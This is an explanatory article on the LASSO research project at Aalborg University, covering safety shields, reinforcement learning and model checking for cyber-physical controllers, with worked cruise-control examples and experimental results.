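# LASSO: Kim Guldstrand Larsen's ERC project on safe, near-optimal controllers for cyber-physical systems

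## The grant and Larsen's case for joining proof with learning

LASSO, short for Learning, Analysis, SynthesiS and Optimization of Cyber-Physical Systems, was a research project at Aalborg University in Denmark. The computer scientist Kim Guldstrand Larsen led it from November 2015 to April 2022 on an Advanced Grant of about 2.5 million euros from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research. A cyber-physical system is software that senses and controls a physical process, such as a heating system, a car or a pacemaker. Much of this software must meet two demands. The first is that it must never do certain things, such as steer one car into another. The second is that it should do its job quickly, cheaply or comfortably within those limits. LASSO set out to meet the first demand by mathematical proof and the second by machine learning.

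### One controller, two demands

Adaptive cruise control shows why safety and good performance are hard to achieve together. Sensors measure the car's own speed and the distance and speed of the car in front. At short intervals, the software chooses one of three actions: accelerate, brake or hold the speed. In this example, safety requires a gap of at least five metres, and good performance means following closely, since long gaps waste road space. A controller that always brakes is safe but useless, while one that always closes the gap will eventually cause a collision.

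A strategy is a rule that gives, for each state of the system, one or more actions the controller may take. Here, a state consists of the two cars' speeds and the distance between them. An engineer can write a strategy by hand and test it on the road, but tests cover only the situations that come up. Model checking examines a mathematical model automatically and exhaustively. For the cruise control, a program works out whether anything the driver in front might do, however unlikely, could bring the gap below five metres. However, every sensor and clock in the model multiplies the number of states, so the computation can become too large for any computer. The result also holds only for the model, so if the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the proof does not apply to the car.

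Reinforcement learning works by repeated trials. A program drives the simulated car thousands of times, gives each trip a penalty score, and shifts towards the actions that led to low scores. It doesn't have to examine every state, and the strategies it learns can be very good on average, but they can fail in rare events. If the car in front never brakes hard during the trials, the training doesn't discourage short gaps. A heavy penalty for collisions makes them rarer in simulation, but it doesn't prove that they cannot happen.

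LASSO did the proof first. It started from a timed game, a model with clocks in which the controller plays against an environment, here the driver in front, that may make any permitted move. A program uses the game to compute a safe strategy, also known as a shield, which in each state permits only actions after which the controller can still meet the safety requirement. Banning gaps under five metres would not be enough. A car doing 110 km/h, twenty metres behind one doing 60, obeys that ban, but if both brake equally hard, the faster car needs about forty metres more to stop and a crash is unavoidable. The shield therefore has to act some seconds earlier, by ruling out the acceleration that led there.

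In most states a shield still permits several actions, and learning is used to search these for the ones with the lowest expected cost. The resulting strategy is near-optimal, meaning that its expected cost is low, as estimated by learning and simulation, but there is no proof that a better one doesn't exist. The tool UPPAAL Stratego performs both the shielding and the learning.

### From UPPAAL to the grant

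Larsen came to the problem through work on proof. On his university page, he describes himself as prime investigator of UPPAAL, a model checker for systems in which timing matters. It is named after Uppsala University in Sweden and Aalborg University, which developed it together. Larsen (2022) outlined the tool's history in *Synthesis of Safe and Optimal Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a lecture at the MOVEP summer school. The original 1995 version verified models that engineers had already built. With UPPAAL Tiga, a 2005 branch, the user instead supplies a timed game and a requirement, and the program computes a strategy that meets the requirement. UPPAAL SMC followed in 2011 for statistical model checking, which estimates the probability or expected value of an outcome from many simulated runs. In 2014, Stratego combined Tiga and SMC with reinforcement learning.

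Stratego, the first version of the idea, is older than LASSO. The grant paid for the theory around the idea, better learning algorithms and trials on real problems, so a fair judgement of the project has to start with those.

Advanced Grants go to established research leaders. They are normally capped at 2.5 million euros over five years, with up to a million more for special costs such as major equipment, according to *ERC Advanced Grant* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds. Larsen applied under the 2014 call. Research Professional News' *8 per cent success rate for ERC advanced grants* (2015) reports that the ERC funded 190 of 2,287 proposals and announced the results on 30 June 2015. In physical sciences and engineering, the ERC domain that includes computer science, 83 of 1,057 applicants succeeded.

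The grant was 2,493,750 euros, 6,250 below the ceiling, and Aalborg University was the only participant, according to *Learning, Analysis, SynthesiS and Optimization of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a data sheet that draws on the EU's open data portal. It was the first ERC Advanced Grant to a Danish computer scientist, as the university noted in its announcement, which LASSO's site carries under the title *Highest Recognition for Danish Professor’s Quest for Better IT*.

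That announcement names three "prime movers" besides Larsen: Radu Mardare and Manfred Jaeger, both associate professors at Aalborg, and Axel Legay of the French research institute INRIA in Rennes. LASSO's team page lists the same four. The publications that CORDIS credits to the project show what each of the three worked on. Mardare co-wrote a long series of papers on distances between probabilistic models, Legay worked with Larsen on statistical model checking, and Jaeger is the first author of a 2019 paper on how Stratego learns in continuous state spaces. Most of the staff budget was meant for a large number of PhD students and postdoctoral researchers.

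The sources give different dates for the project. The announcement gives a duration of five years, and Aalborg University's list of Larsen's projects has 2015–2020. The data sheet gives a start date of 1 November 2015 and an end date of 31 October 2021. But the fourth and last reporting period in CORDIS's *Learning, Analysis, SynthesiS and Optimization of Cyber-Physical Systems* ran from 1 May 2020 to 30 April 2022. The simplest explanation is that later extensions brought a five-year plan to six and a half years. On that reading, papers from 2021 on storm water ponds or drone fleets fall within the grant period, although the 2015–2020 dates would exclude them.

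The official objective, as CORDIS has it, starts from a complaint about engineering practice. Companies lack a well-founded framework for building systems that are "both trustworthy and efficient", and growing complexity makes existing methods harder to use. LASSO promised four things in response, more or less in line with its name:

- models that describe software and physical parts together, with quantities such as time and energy, and efficient ways to analyse them;
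- methods to learn a model of a component whose inner workings nobody knows;
- automatic construction of missing control software from a specification;
- optimisation of that software, with explicit trade-offs between safety constraints and performance.

The project also had a more theoretical aim, a "complete metric approximation theory". A metric here is a measure of distance between two models. Real systems are usually too large to check, so researchers check a smaller or learned model instead, and then need to know how far off the result can be for the original system. A suitable metric lets them quantify that error. Larsen says little about this part of the plan in his public statements, but combining proof with learning depends on it wherever the model comes from data.

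In its last periodic report on CORDIS, the project team considers the metric theory established and describes Stratego's strategies as "both safe and optimal". It also claims that industrial take-up was "much faster than anticipated". "Optimal" is too strong for the learned part, which is near-optimal in the sense above. Larsen has been more careful, at least on his slides comparing cruise-control strategies, where he puts "optimal" in quotation marks.

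### Larsen's argument in public

The earliest statement of Larsen's case is in the award announcement. The text probably dates from mid-2015, soon after the ERC published its results, but Nielsen (2016) did not post it on the project's website until 30 April 2016. Larsen starts from the premise that computers will end up controlling "all possible processes and systems in the physical environment", and that something has to be done about the complexity. He explains that model checking lets researchers say exactly what a system will do and guarantee that it works, but that the models are enormously complex and hard to create. His example of machine learning is a camera's automatic mode, which won't get every picture perfect, though the owner is still glad of the better photographs.

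Larsen draws a comparison with a car. The brakes "absolutely have to work every time and on time", but the radio allows for compromise because nobody's life depends on it. He presents the project as a confrontation between two techniques, one suited to each kind of part.

The brakes and radio example explains well why engineers need two standards, but it is a less good picture of what LASSO built. Brakes and radio are separate parts, so a manufacturer could verify the brakes and train the radio. The cruise control is more difficult because a single piece of software has to satisfy both standards in the same decision, and the announcement has no example of that kind.

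By 2021, machine learning was in wide use in such systems, and Larsen now spoke of it mainly as a source of danger. In Aalborg University's announcement of a new grant, *DKK 30 mill project grant for providing a safety shield for machine* (2021), he says that learning is great for many systems, but that trouble starts when a system meets a situation that was missing from its training data. A Tesla, for instance, may smash into the side of the road if it does not recognise the objects around it. He proposes "a kind of safety shield" that keeps the system out of situations where things go wrong. He adds that this also means looking much further ahead, as in the example of the car closing in at 110 km/h. "I am not saying that things will be 100 percent accurate", he says, but he hopes and believes that the project will get a long way towards that.

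The shield illustrates the case for joining proof with learning better than the brakes and the radio do, because it combines both in one controller. But the Tesla example is harder than it looks. A shield uses the state of the system, such as the distance to an obstacle, to decide which actions are safe. If the cameras miss the obstacle, the shield uses the wrong state and may permit the action that causes the crash. To cover this case, the model has to include possible sensor errors, and games in which the controller sees only part of the state are much harder to solve. A shield does help when the sensors are right but the strategy's training did not cover the situation, which is the other danger Larsen warns about.

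Both texts use the phrase "absolute guarantees", but only the award announcement attributes it to Larsen. There he describes model checking by itself as "a technique that provides absolute guarantees by taking everything into account". In the 2021 interview, the press office writes of techniques "capable of offering absolute guarantees", a few lines above Larsen's remark that he does not promise 100 percent. The claim and the remark can both be true, because a proof about a model is absolute but a real car never matches the model exactly. The interview does not make clear whether Larsen had this gap in mind or the limits on the size of problem that the tools can handle.

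In his 2022 MOVEP lecture, which was for specialists, Larsen gave the conditions on this claim. His slides define a safe controller as one that functions correctly "under stated conditions for a specified period of time", and an optimal controller as one that achieves a chosen criterion. He also adds a third requirement, missing from the newspaper-style statements, that the controller be compact enough to fit on the small computer inside the product. In the cruise control example, the full strategy covers 6 million configurations and takes up 4 megabytes, while a decision tree, a nested list of yes-or-no questions, brings it down to 65 lines.

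The lecture's main example was a farming challenge from a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in October 2019. Two robots travel between a silo and a field along a shared road, and the safety requirement is that they never occupy the same segment at the same time. When the robots chose at random among the moves the shield permitted, they earned an average reward of 339 over 300 simulated runs. After learning inside the shield, they averaged 969. This nearly threefold gain shows that a shield can leave a lot of room for improvement, but it is measured against random choice. A competent programmer's hand-written schedule would have been a harder baseline to beat.

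Larsen closed by listing work still in progress. One item was partial observability, where the controller cannot observe the whole state, as in the Tesla example. Another was whether the learning method converges, meaning that its estimates settle on the right values as the number of trials grows.

### The successor, S4OS, and who paid for what

The 2021 grant came from Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation whose Villum Investigator programme chose ten researchers from 72 applicants that year. Villum Fonden's *S4OS* (2021) records an award of 30 million kroner, about 4 million euros, which is well above LASSO's budget. According to its full title, the project aims for "Safe, Small, Secure and Optimal" strategies for cyber-physical systems, and for methods of analysis and synthesis that scale to large problems. It runs for six years from September 2021.

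Much of the plan continues LASSO by combining machine learning and model-based verification in one framework, with tools that scale. The words "small" and "secure" are new in the title. "Small" refers to the compactness described in the 2022 lecture, and "secure" extends the guarantees to cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The project description adds that the finished systems should be open to certification, so that a manufacturer could show an outside body that they meet the constraints.

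LASSO and S4OS overlapped for eight months, from September 2021 to April 2022. S4OS cannot have funded Stratego results from before the overlap, and work that began afterwards was funded by S4OS or another grant. For papers from the overlap, and for those published late, the acknowledgements are needed to identify the grant. Attribution is also difficult in the earlier years because there were other funders. Aalborg University lists Larsen as site leader of Cassting, an EU project on game-based synthesis that ran from 2013 to 2016, and as director of DiCyPS, a centre for transport and energy applications with money from Innovation Fund Denmark. The 2016 floor-heating study, which CORDIS lists among LASSO's publications, grew out of Cassting's collaboration with a Danish company. CORDIS also lists a tutorial on UPPAAL SMC whose publisher's identifier dates from 2014, a year before LASSO began.

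## What is proved: safe strategies and distances between models

LASSO's claims rest on two sets of proofs. The first supports Stratego's guarantee that a controller following its safe strategy cannot break the safety requirement in the model. The second is the metric theory, which measures distances between probabilistic models. Both bear on an old objection to this kind of work, that a proof about a model is worth little if the model is wrong.

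### The Stratego procedure

Stratego starts from a hybrid Markov decision process, a model that mixes controller choices, chance, discrete modes and continuously changing quantities. *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) defines it by five parts: the controller's modes, the environment's modes, the continuous variables, a rule for how the variables change in each combination of modes, and the probabilities with which the environment switches mode. In the cruise control example, the controlled car, Ego, follows another car, Front. The modes are their accelerations, the variables are their speeds and the gap between them, and the rule is the ordinary law of motion.

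Larsen (2019) summarises what happens next in *Synthesis of Safe, Optimal and Compact Strategies for Stochastic Hybrid Games*:

1. The engineer supplies the model, a safety requirement and a cost to minimise.
2. The tool drops the probabilities. This leaves a timed game, in which the environment may make any move that had a probability above zero.
3. UPPAAL Tiga solves the game and returns the most permissive safe strategy, which allows every action compatible with safety.
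4. The tool goes back to the original model, probabilities included, and restricts the controller to the safe strategy.
5. Reinforcement learning settles on one of the permitted actions in each state.

Dropping the probabilities makes the guarantee independent of how likely each event is. In a toy example on UPPAAL's website, a traveller must get from Aalborg to Sydney within 60 minutes by bike, car or train. The car is quick in easy traffic, but it has a 1-in-11 risk of meeting heavy traffic, which can stretch the trip to 140 minutes. A strategy that only minimises the average time takes the car, averages 15.4 minutes and meets the deadline in about 94% of cases. The safe strategy rules the car out because heavy traffic is possible, and would do so even if the risk were one in a million. It allows the bike, which never takes more than 45 minutes, and also the train, as long as there is time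 to go back for the bike. Learning within these limits brings the average down from 33 minutes to 22.4.

Any violation of the safety requirement happens after a finite number of moves. If each of those moves has a probability above zero, so does the whole sequence. A strategy that violates the requirement with probability zero therefore has no run that violates it. The proof still holds if an engineer misjudges how often drivers brake hard, even by a factor of a thousand, but it fails if the model leaves out a move that drivers can make.

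Learning preserves the safety guarantee because it chooses only among actions that the safe strategy permits, so every run of the learned strategy is also a run of the safe one. If the learning goes badly, the controller performs poorly but is still safe.

### Computing the safe states

For a game with finitely many states, the computation starts with all the states that meet the requirement. It then deletes every state in which each available action could lead outside the set. These deletions can leave other states without a safe action, so the program repeats the step until a round deletes nothing. In each remaining state, the controller has at least one action whose every outcome stays in the set, and the safe strategy permits exactly those actions. If a state is deleted in round ten, the environment can force a violation from it within ten decisions, whatever the controller does.

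Real-valued clocks have infinitely many possible values, so Tiga works with sets of values at once. *Efficient Analysis and Synthesis of Complex Quantitative Systems* (Jensen, 2018), a doctoral thesis that Larsen supervised, says that Tiga also uses an on-the-fly algorithm. Such an algorithm explores the game while solving it, so it doesn't have to list every state beforehand.

To illustrate the deletion on the cruise control, suppose Ego decides once a second, both cars can brake at 2 m/s², neither can reverse, and the gap must stay above 5 m. If Front has stopped and Ego is approaching at 2 m/s with a gap of 5.5 m, Ego rolls another metre even if it brakes. That leaves 4.5 m, so round one deletes this state. At 4 m/s and 8.5 m, braking for a second takes Ego into the state just deleted, so round two deletes this one as well. Round ten deletes a state in which Ego drives at 20 m/s, Front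 drives at 10 m/s and the gap is 79.5 m. If Front brakes hard, Ego can no longer keep the gap above 5 m, even though the state doesn't look dangerous yet.

The same speeds give the thresholds for each action. In the worst case, Front brakes at once and stops after 25 m, while Ego carries out its chosen action for one second and then brakes to a halt.

| Ego's action for the next second | Distance Ego covers before it stops | Gap needed now |
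|---|---|---|
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 100 m | about 80 m |
| Hold speed | 20 + 100 = 120 m | about 100 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 21 + 121 = 142 m | about 122 m |

The gap needed is Ego's distance minus Front's 25 m, plus the 5 m margin. Between 80 and 100 m the safe strategy permits only braking, so learning can improve the choice of action only above 100 m. Between 100 and 122 m Ego may also hold its speed, and beyond that it may take any of the three actions.

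The published case study goes back to *Safe and Optimal Adaptive Cruise Control* (Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist, 2015), presented some weeks before the grant began. In the version on UPPAAL's website, Ego also decides once a second, must keep the distance above 5, and commits to its action before Front does. However, the game uses whole-number approximations of speed and distance, the sensor has a limited range, and the cars can drive backwards. If both cars in the illustrative example could reverse at up to 10 m/s, Front could stop and then back towards Ego, and even braking would be safe only at distances of about 130 m or more.

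Larsen (2017) told an audience of Danish companies and researchers that Ego must avoid a crash "no matter what Front is doing". When Ego drives at random in the model, the probability that the distance falls to 5 or below within 100 seconds is 85 to 86%. The safe strategy prevents this, but Ego may fall far behind, and the average distance is 138. Learning within the safe strategy reduces the average distance to 24.

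Two later additions cover cases this guarantee misses. One deals with the time between decisions. If Ego is approaching Front at 2 m/s but brakes while Front accelerates, the distance between them can be 5.3 m at two successive decisions and still fall to 4.8 m in between. Ashok and colleagues account for this with a set-based Euler method, which calculates bounds on the continuous variables throughout the interval.

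The other addition preserves the guarantee when a strategy is compressed to fit a small on-board computer. Larsen warns that neural networks are compact but "may easily destroy the guarantee of safety", since they reproduce the strategy only approximately. Ashok and colleagues use decision trees instead. Each leaf of a tree covers many states, and ordinary tree learning assigns it the action that suits most of them. Their version permits an action only if the safe strategy permits it in every state of the leaf. For the cruise control, the resulting tree had 2,713 nodes, while a hand-designed tree based on the physics of braking had 25.

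### Distances between probabilistic models

LASSO's other theoretical line starts with Markov chains, which are models that move between states at random, with no choice of actions. Each state has a label that an observer sees and a probability for each possible next state. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label and move to equivalent states with the same probabilities. Bisimilarity is the classical way to compare states, but it is too strict for measured data. If a probability is 0.1 in one model and 0.1001 in the other, the states are not bisimilar, although the difference is negligible for most purposes.

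Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2018), in *On the Metric-based Approximate Minimization of Markov Chains*, work with a graded version, the discounted bisimilarity distance. It lies between 0 and 1:

- if two states have different labels, their distance is 1;
- if they have the same label, their distance is the discount, a number up to 1, times the cost of the cheapest matching of their successors.

Matching pairs the probability that one state spreads over its successors with the probability that the other state spreads over its own. Each matched portion of probability is weighted by the distance between the two successors. Because this defines distances in terms of other distances, the definition takes the smallest solution of the resulting equations.

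For example, a steady state repeats forever, while a leaky state with the same label stays put with probability 0.9 at each step and moves to a differently labelled state with probability 0.1. The distance between the two states is *d*. Their successors can be matched in only one way, with 0.9 of the probability at distance *d* and 0.1 at distance 1. With a discount of 0.9, *d* = 0.9 × (0.9*d* + 0.1), so *d* = 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47.

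Bacci and colleagues prove that the probability of any event differs between the models by at most the distance, provided that each step may also end the run, with a probability of one minus the discount. In the example, such a run reaches the other label with probability 0.09/0.19 from the leaky state and never from the steady state, so the difference equals the distance. For an ordinary run, the difference in an event's probability over the first *n* steps is therefore at most the distance divided by the discount to the power of *n*. At a discount of 0.9, a distance of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.03 over ten steps. Over fifty steps the limit is useless because it exceeds 1, and probabilities can't differ by more than that.

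The same paper, which acknowledges LASSO among several funders, studies how to find the best small substitute for a large model, meaning the chain with at most *k* states at the smallest distance from the original. A best substitute always exists, but merging the two most similar states may not find it. In one example, merging gives a distance of at least 1/4, while another chain of the same size achieves 1/6. Even deciding whether any chain of a given size lies within a given distance is NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known, and the solvers the team tried failed beyond five states. The team therefore also offers a faster heuristic, which is not guaranteed to find the best substitute.

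### Learning a model by testing

A distance helps only if there are two models to compare, and engineers have no model of many components. In *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2019), Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, including Larsen, build a model from tests. Their method extends L\*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning automata by asking questions, to systems that respond to inputs with some randomness.

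The learner can reset the system, give it an input and observe the output. It keeps a table of the histories it has tried and how often each output followed. If two histories end in the same output and a statistical test finds no difference in the outputs that follow, the learner treats them as the same state. Where it has too few observations, it adds a transition to a "chaos" state and concentrates further tests on those gaps. It also tests the current model against the system and extends the table when the two disagree.

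Tappler and colleagues prove that, as the number of tests grows without limit, the learned model acquires the right states and transitions with probability one, and its probabilities converge to the true ones. The theorem assumes that the system is a finite Markov decision process and that each output reveals which state came next. It applies to a simplified version of the algorithm, with purely random inputs and a statistical test that becomes stricter as data accumulate, whereas the experiments used more efficient settings.

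In one of these, a robot moved around a grid with 35 states. After about 390,000 test runs, the learner had found all 35 states, and its model was at distance 0.14 from the true one, at a discount of 0.9. With the same amount of data, an existing method found 21 states, and its model was at distance 0.52. For three queries about the robot's best chance of reaching its goal, the values computed from the new model were within 0.015 of the true values.

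### When the model is wrong

All of these proofs depend on a condition stated in Jensen's thesis, that the model "has to include the behavior of the environment under control" for synthesis to be correct. Even a small mismatch between the model and the environment can be serious. If Ego can brake at only 1.5 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 133 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the safe gap grows from 80 to about 113 m. A shield built for dry roads would let Ego come closer than 113 m. A model with only Ego and Front also leaves out cars that cut in ahead, which Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek include in *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control*.

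A partial remedy is to give the environment more moves. An engineer who isn't sure about the brakes can let the environment choose any strength between 1.5 and 2 m/s², and the safe strategy will keep the larger gap, which takes up more road. But if the environment may also have another car cut in at any distance, the deletion leaves no safe states. Somebody therefore has to decide which events to count as possible, and the proof doesn't show whether that decision is right.

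The distance theory measures differences in probability, while the safety proof depends on which events are possible. If the leaky state leaves with probability 0.001 per step instead of 0.1, its distance from the steady state falls below 0.01. But if the other label means a crash, the leaky state can still lead to one, so it isn't safe like the steady state. A safety guarantee for one model may therefore not hold for another, even when the distance between them is small. The distance is better suited to the other half of what Stratego does, where wrong probabilities distort the expected cost.

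Model learning does address what is possible, but the convergence theorem gives no point at which a tester can be sure that nothing is missing. Tappler and colleagues ran into this problem with a protocol in which two processes toss coins until they agree. The true model had 272 states and the learned one 163, yet the distance between them was only 0.11, smaller than for the robot. In the learned model, the processes could never finish with one on heads and the other on tails. In the true model, the probability of this is up to 0.107, but only 0.0017 within the first 40 steps, so short tests missed it. A shield computed from the learned model would not have accounted for that outcome.

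The chaos state might have connected the two lines of work. If a safety game counted it as a violation, the shield would avoid actions that the learner had not tested enough. This would still miss some omissions, because after a set number of tests the learner treats any outcome that has not occurred as impossible. Another obstacle is that the learner produces finite models, while Stratego's contain continuous variables. CORDIS lists at least ten LASSO publications on distances and metrics, alongside those on Stratego. But the safety proof that Ashok and colleagues describe uses neither the distance results nor the learning algorithm, and it takes the engineer's model as given.

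## What experiments show: learning inside a safe strategy

The safety proof does not show how well a controller performs. It also assumes that a program can compute the shield in reasonable time and that the result fits on a small device. The evidence on these points comes from computational experiments that use a simulated model in place of the physical system. Two of the studies appeared in 2019, during LASSO. The rest appeared after the grant ended in April 2022, and S4OS partly funded most of those from Aalborg.

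### Learning in a continuous state space

Speeds, temperatures and distances can take infinitely many values, so a learner cannot keep a separate cost estimate for every state. Stratego's original method learned from filtered batches of simulated runs. In *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball* (2019), Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues replaced it with two methods that update after each run. CORDIS lists the paper among LASSO's publications.

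Both methods divide the state space into regions and store a Q-value for each region and action. The Q-value estimates the total cost if the controller takes that action there and the lowest-cost actions afterwards. After each run, Q-learning updates these estimates from the last step to the first. For each step, it adds the step's cost to the lowest Q-value in the region where the step ended, then takes a weighted average of this sum and the old estimate. In the experiments, the new sum always had at least half the weight, so the influence of older samples faded quickly.

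M-learning first builds a small model. It counts how often each action led from one region to another, records the average cost of the move, and calculates the Q-values from these figures. This method uses all past samples but requires more computation.

Each action starts with a single region covering the whole state space. For each region, the program considers one possible cut per variable, such as a ball's height, and tracks the mean and variance of the cost estimates on each side. If the two sides keep differing, it makes the cut. Regions therefore become small where the right action depends on small differences in the state and stay large elsewhere.

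In a small example, the state is a number from 0 to 10, and a run ends once the number exceeds 9. On each turn the controller either resets the number to 0 at no cost or keeps it at a cost of 15. A new number is then drawn at random between the current one and 10, and each unit of increase costs 2. Choosing at random costs 81.73 on average, while the learned strategy, which resets when the number is 4.8 or below, costs 48.16. When the range is divided into only three regions, the best and worst cases within each region place the lowest possible cost between 23.6 and 152. Jaeger and colleagues prove that such bounds converge to the true value as the regions shrink, provided that runs have a fixed maximum length and that costs and probabilities vary continuously.

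The proof assumes that the lowest and highest costs and probabilities in each region are known, but no algorithm can compute them in general for models this expressive. Stratego estimates these values from samples and uses heuristics to decide where to split regions. In 2019 it was not known whether this procedure converges, and Larsen still listed the question as work in progress in 2022.

The team compared the new methods with the best older algorithm for each model and training budget. In one family of models, a piston hits bouncing balls to keep them moving with as few hits as possible. The other models covered floor heating, motorway driving and a home's energy supply; the home energy model came from an industrial partner. The team trained each method 50 times and tested every strategy on 1,000 runs. The table gives the median cost after 100 and 10,000 training runs; lower is better.

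| Model | Older method | Q-learning | M-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball | 354 → 160 | 75 → 40 | 188 → 39 |
| Three balls | 10,635 → 9,283 | 362 → 128 | 1,032 → 250 |
| Floor heating, first version | 367 → 310 | 568 → 278 | 419 → 267 |
| Motorway, three cars | 0 → 6 | 163 → 8 | 138 → 14 |
| Motorway, four cars, overtaking | 104 → 71 | 160 → 22 | 156 → 12 |
| Home energy, first version | 40 → 35 | 243 → 26 | 39 → 22 |

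With enough training, the new methods beat the older one in five of these six rows, and by a wide margin with three balls. But on the three-car motorway, the older method had the lowest median at every budget. Jaeger and colleagues stress that the older method's results there got worse with more training, and suspect that the filtering favoured lucky runs. That is a fair criticism of its convergence, but it would still have given a user of that model better results. Q-learning generally needed 50 to 70% of the older method's computing time and M-learning 70 to 85%, although on the motorway M-learning took up to five times as long as Q-learning.

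None of these strategies was proven safe. In the motorway models, for example, only the cost function discouraged collisions. The study therefore supports the learning part of Stratego, and its gains apply to shielded controllers only to the extent that learning works similarly inside a shield.

### Strategies small enough for a device

Stratego writes a strategy as a list of states and actions. In the slides for their SOS study, Ashok and colleagues say such lists are impossible for people to understand and too big for microcontrollers, the small processors in many products. Their decision trees replace the list and keep the safety guarantee.

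Only 304,752 of the nearly 6 million entries in the cruise control list involved a decision, so the fair baseline for the tree's 2,713 nodes is that smaller number, which gives a reduction by a factor of about 110. For the heating of a two-room flat, the tree represented 509,715 decisions with 487 nodes, a reduction by a factor of over 1,000. Binary decision diagrams, the usual compact format in verification, needed a median of 20,214 nodes for the same flat. In a model with two water tanks, the tree had a single node, which showed that the strategy was trivial.

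These trees reproduce the learned strategy exactly, so they have the same cost. To get smaller trees, Ashok and colleagues simplify the safe strategy before learning. They either merge neighbouring leaves, keeping only the actions allowed in both, or stop splitting groups of states below a certain size. Stratego then learns again using only the remaining actions, which are still safe because the original safe strategy allowed them. The learned strategy cannot be simplified by merging in this way because it has only one action per state, so leaves with different actions have none in common.

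The smaller trees perform worse. For cruise control, performance is measured by the distance to the car in front added up over a run, and lower is better. One round of merging cut the tree to 1,725 nodes and raised the total distance from 2,627 to 3,618. A second round gave 1,267 nodes and a total of 4,240. When the team also left groups of fewer than 20 states undivided, the tree shrank only a little further, to 1,131 nodes, but the total jumped to 14,039. If these runs lasted 100 seconds, as in the original case study, the average distance was 140, about the same as for a car that chooses at random among the safe actions, so the simplification had removed practically all the benefit of learning.

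In the flat, one mildly simplified version had a cost about 5% lower than the full version. Ashok and colleagues suggest that permitting fewer actions made the search easier. But the costs at neighbouring settings differ by more than that, so chance variation in training could also explain the lower cost.

### Shields computed by simulation

In the earlier cruise control studies, researchers had designed the safe strategy by hand for that one model. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that does not need this manual work. S4OS and DIREC, a Danish centre for digital research, funded the study. The method divides the state space into a grid of equal cells and calculates, for each cell and action, which cells the system can be in at the next decision. These transitions define a finite game, which the program solves by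 deleting unsafe cells until nothing changes.

Finding out which cells an action can reach is difficult, and for many models with curved motion and sudden jumps, no algorithm can do it exactly. Brorholt and colleagues therefore place evenly spaced starting points in each cell, for example four per variable, and simulate from each one until the next decision. A cell counts as reachable if at least one simulation ends there. If the model includes randomness, they also sample the possible random values evenly or use the worst one, such as the bounce that takes the most speed from a ball.

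They prove that the shield is safe for the original model if the list of reachable cells is complete. Sampling can only err by missing cells. If a missed cell is unsafe, the shield may permit an action that leads there, so the hard guarantee no longer holds. JuliaReach, the tool they used for comparison, may instead include cells that the system can never reach, which makes a shield too strict but keeps it safe.

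Computing a shield for the bouncing ball on a fine grid took 19 minutes with sampling and 41 hours with JuliaReach. The two shields largely agreed. With a coarser time step, JuliaReach ran for over 24 hours and then classified even the initial state as unsafe.

To check a sampled shield, the team let a controller pick at random among the permitted actions for a million runs. A trained controller might have avoided unsafe states by itself, which would have tested the shield less. This check revealed one unsafe shield for the ball, computed on a coarser grid with only four starting points per cell. No run was unsafe with 16 or more points per cell, or with the accepted shields for three other models (cruise control, a voltage converter and an oil pump). For these three, the team states with 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of runs are safe.

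That figure is compatible with up to five failures in a million runs. It also applies only to a controller that moves at random. A trained controller may spend more time at the edge of what the shield permits, where a missing cell matters most.

The same study compared two ways to use a shield. One applies it during learning, so the learner tries only permitted actions. The other trains a controller without the shield, then adds it to replace unsafe choices. For cruise control, the controller trained with the shield had a cost of 6,912. When the shield was added afterwards and picked replacements at random, the cost was 11,371 and the shield intervened 13.5 times per run. Choosing replacements for low cost reduced the total only to 10,768.

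The difference arose because the freely trained controller had learned a plan that depended on unsafe moves, so each correction left it in a situation the plan did not suit. Controllers without any shield had the lowest costs when the penalty for violations was small, but they broke the safety requirement. Larger penalties made violations rarer but did not rule them out. The experiments therefore support the order Stratego had used from the start, which is to establish the safe strategy first and then learn inside it.

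### Larger systems and automatic tools

A grid soon becomes too large because each added variable multiplies the number of cells. Even with only two variables, the ball's shield needed 520,000 cells, partly because cells are rectangular while a ball in flight follows a curve through height and speed. A cell that the curve crosses at an angle leads to several others, and it is deleted if any of them is unsafe.

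In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues changed the coordinates instead of refining the grid. They replaced the ball's height with its mechanical energy, which stays constant in free flight, so a flying ball moves along a row of cells. This reduced the grid to 650 cells and cut the computation time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. In a satellite model, polar coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300. S4OS, DIREC and Independent Research Fund Denmark supported the work.

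The satellite experiment also shows how an overly strict shield harms performance. The satellite's task was to visit as many targets as possible while avoiding obstacles. It scored 1.123 with no shield, 0.786 with the shield on the original grid and 1.499 with the shield on the transformed grid. The original shield had closed off a wide, safe area around the central obstacle.

Finding good coordinates takes insight, though. Energy and speed work for the ball, but energy and height don't show whether it is rising or falling, so the program deletes every cell. For a pole balanced on a cart, the team knew of no suitable physical law, so they fitted a curve to a rough first shield. This saved little because the grid only shrank from 900 cells to 400, and both versions took less than a second.

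The number of variables grows even faster with several controllers. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling studied a column of cars in which each car sees only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Computing a joint shield for just three cars was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the team cut the maximum permitted gap from 200 metres to 50, computing the joint shield took 78 minutes, while computing separate shields took 3 seconds.

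Separate shields do not work without further assumptions, because a car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it. In the model, a collision brings both cars to a standstill, and the car that was hit may then be unable to avoid another crash. Each shield is therefore designed on the assumption that the car behind keeps its distance, which that car's own shield ensures. The last car's shield needs no such assumption, so the argument isn't circular. Brorholt and colleagues use this argument to prove that the whole column is safe in their finite-state model. The cars need no radio contact, but an engineer has to find suitable assumptions, which the researchers call "an art".

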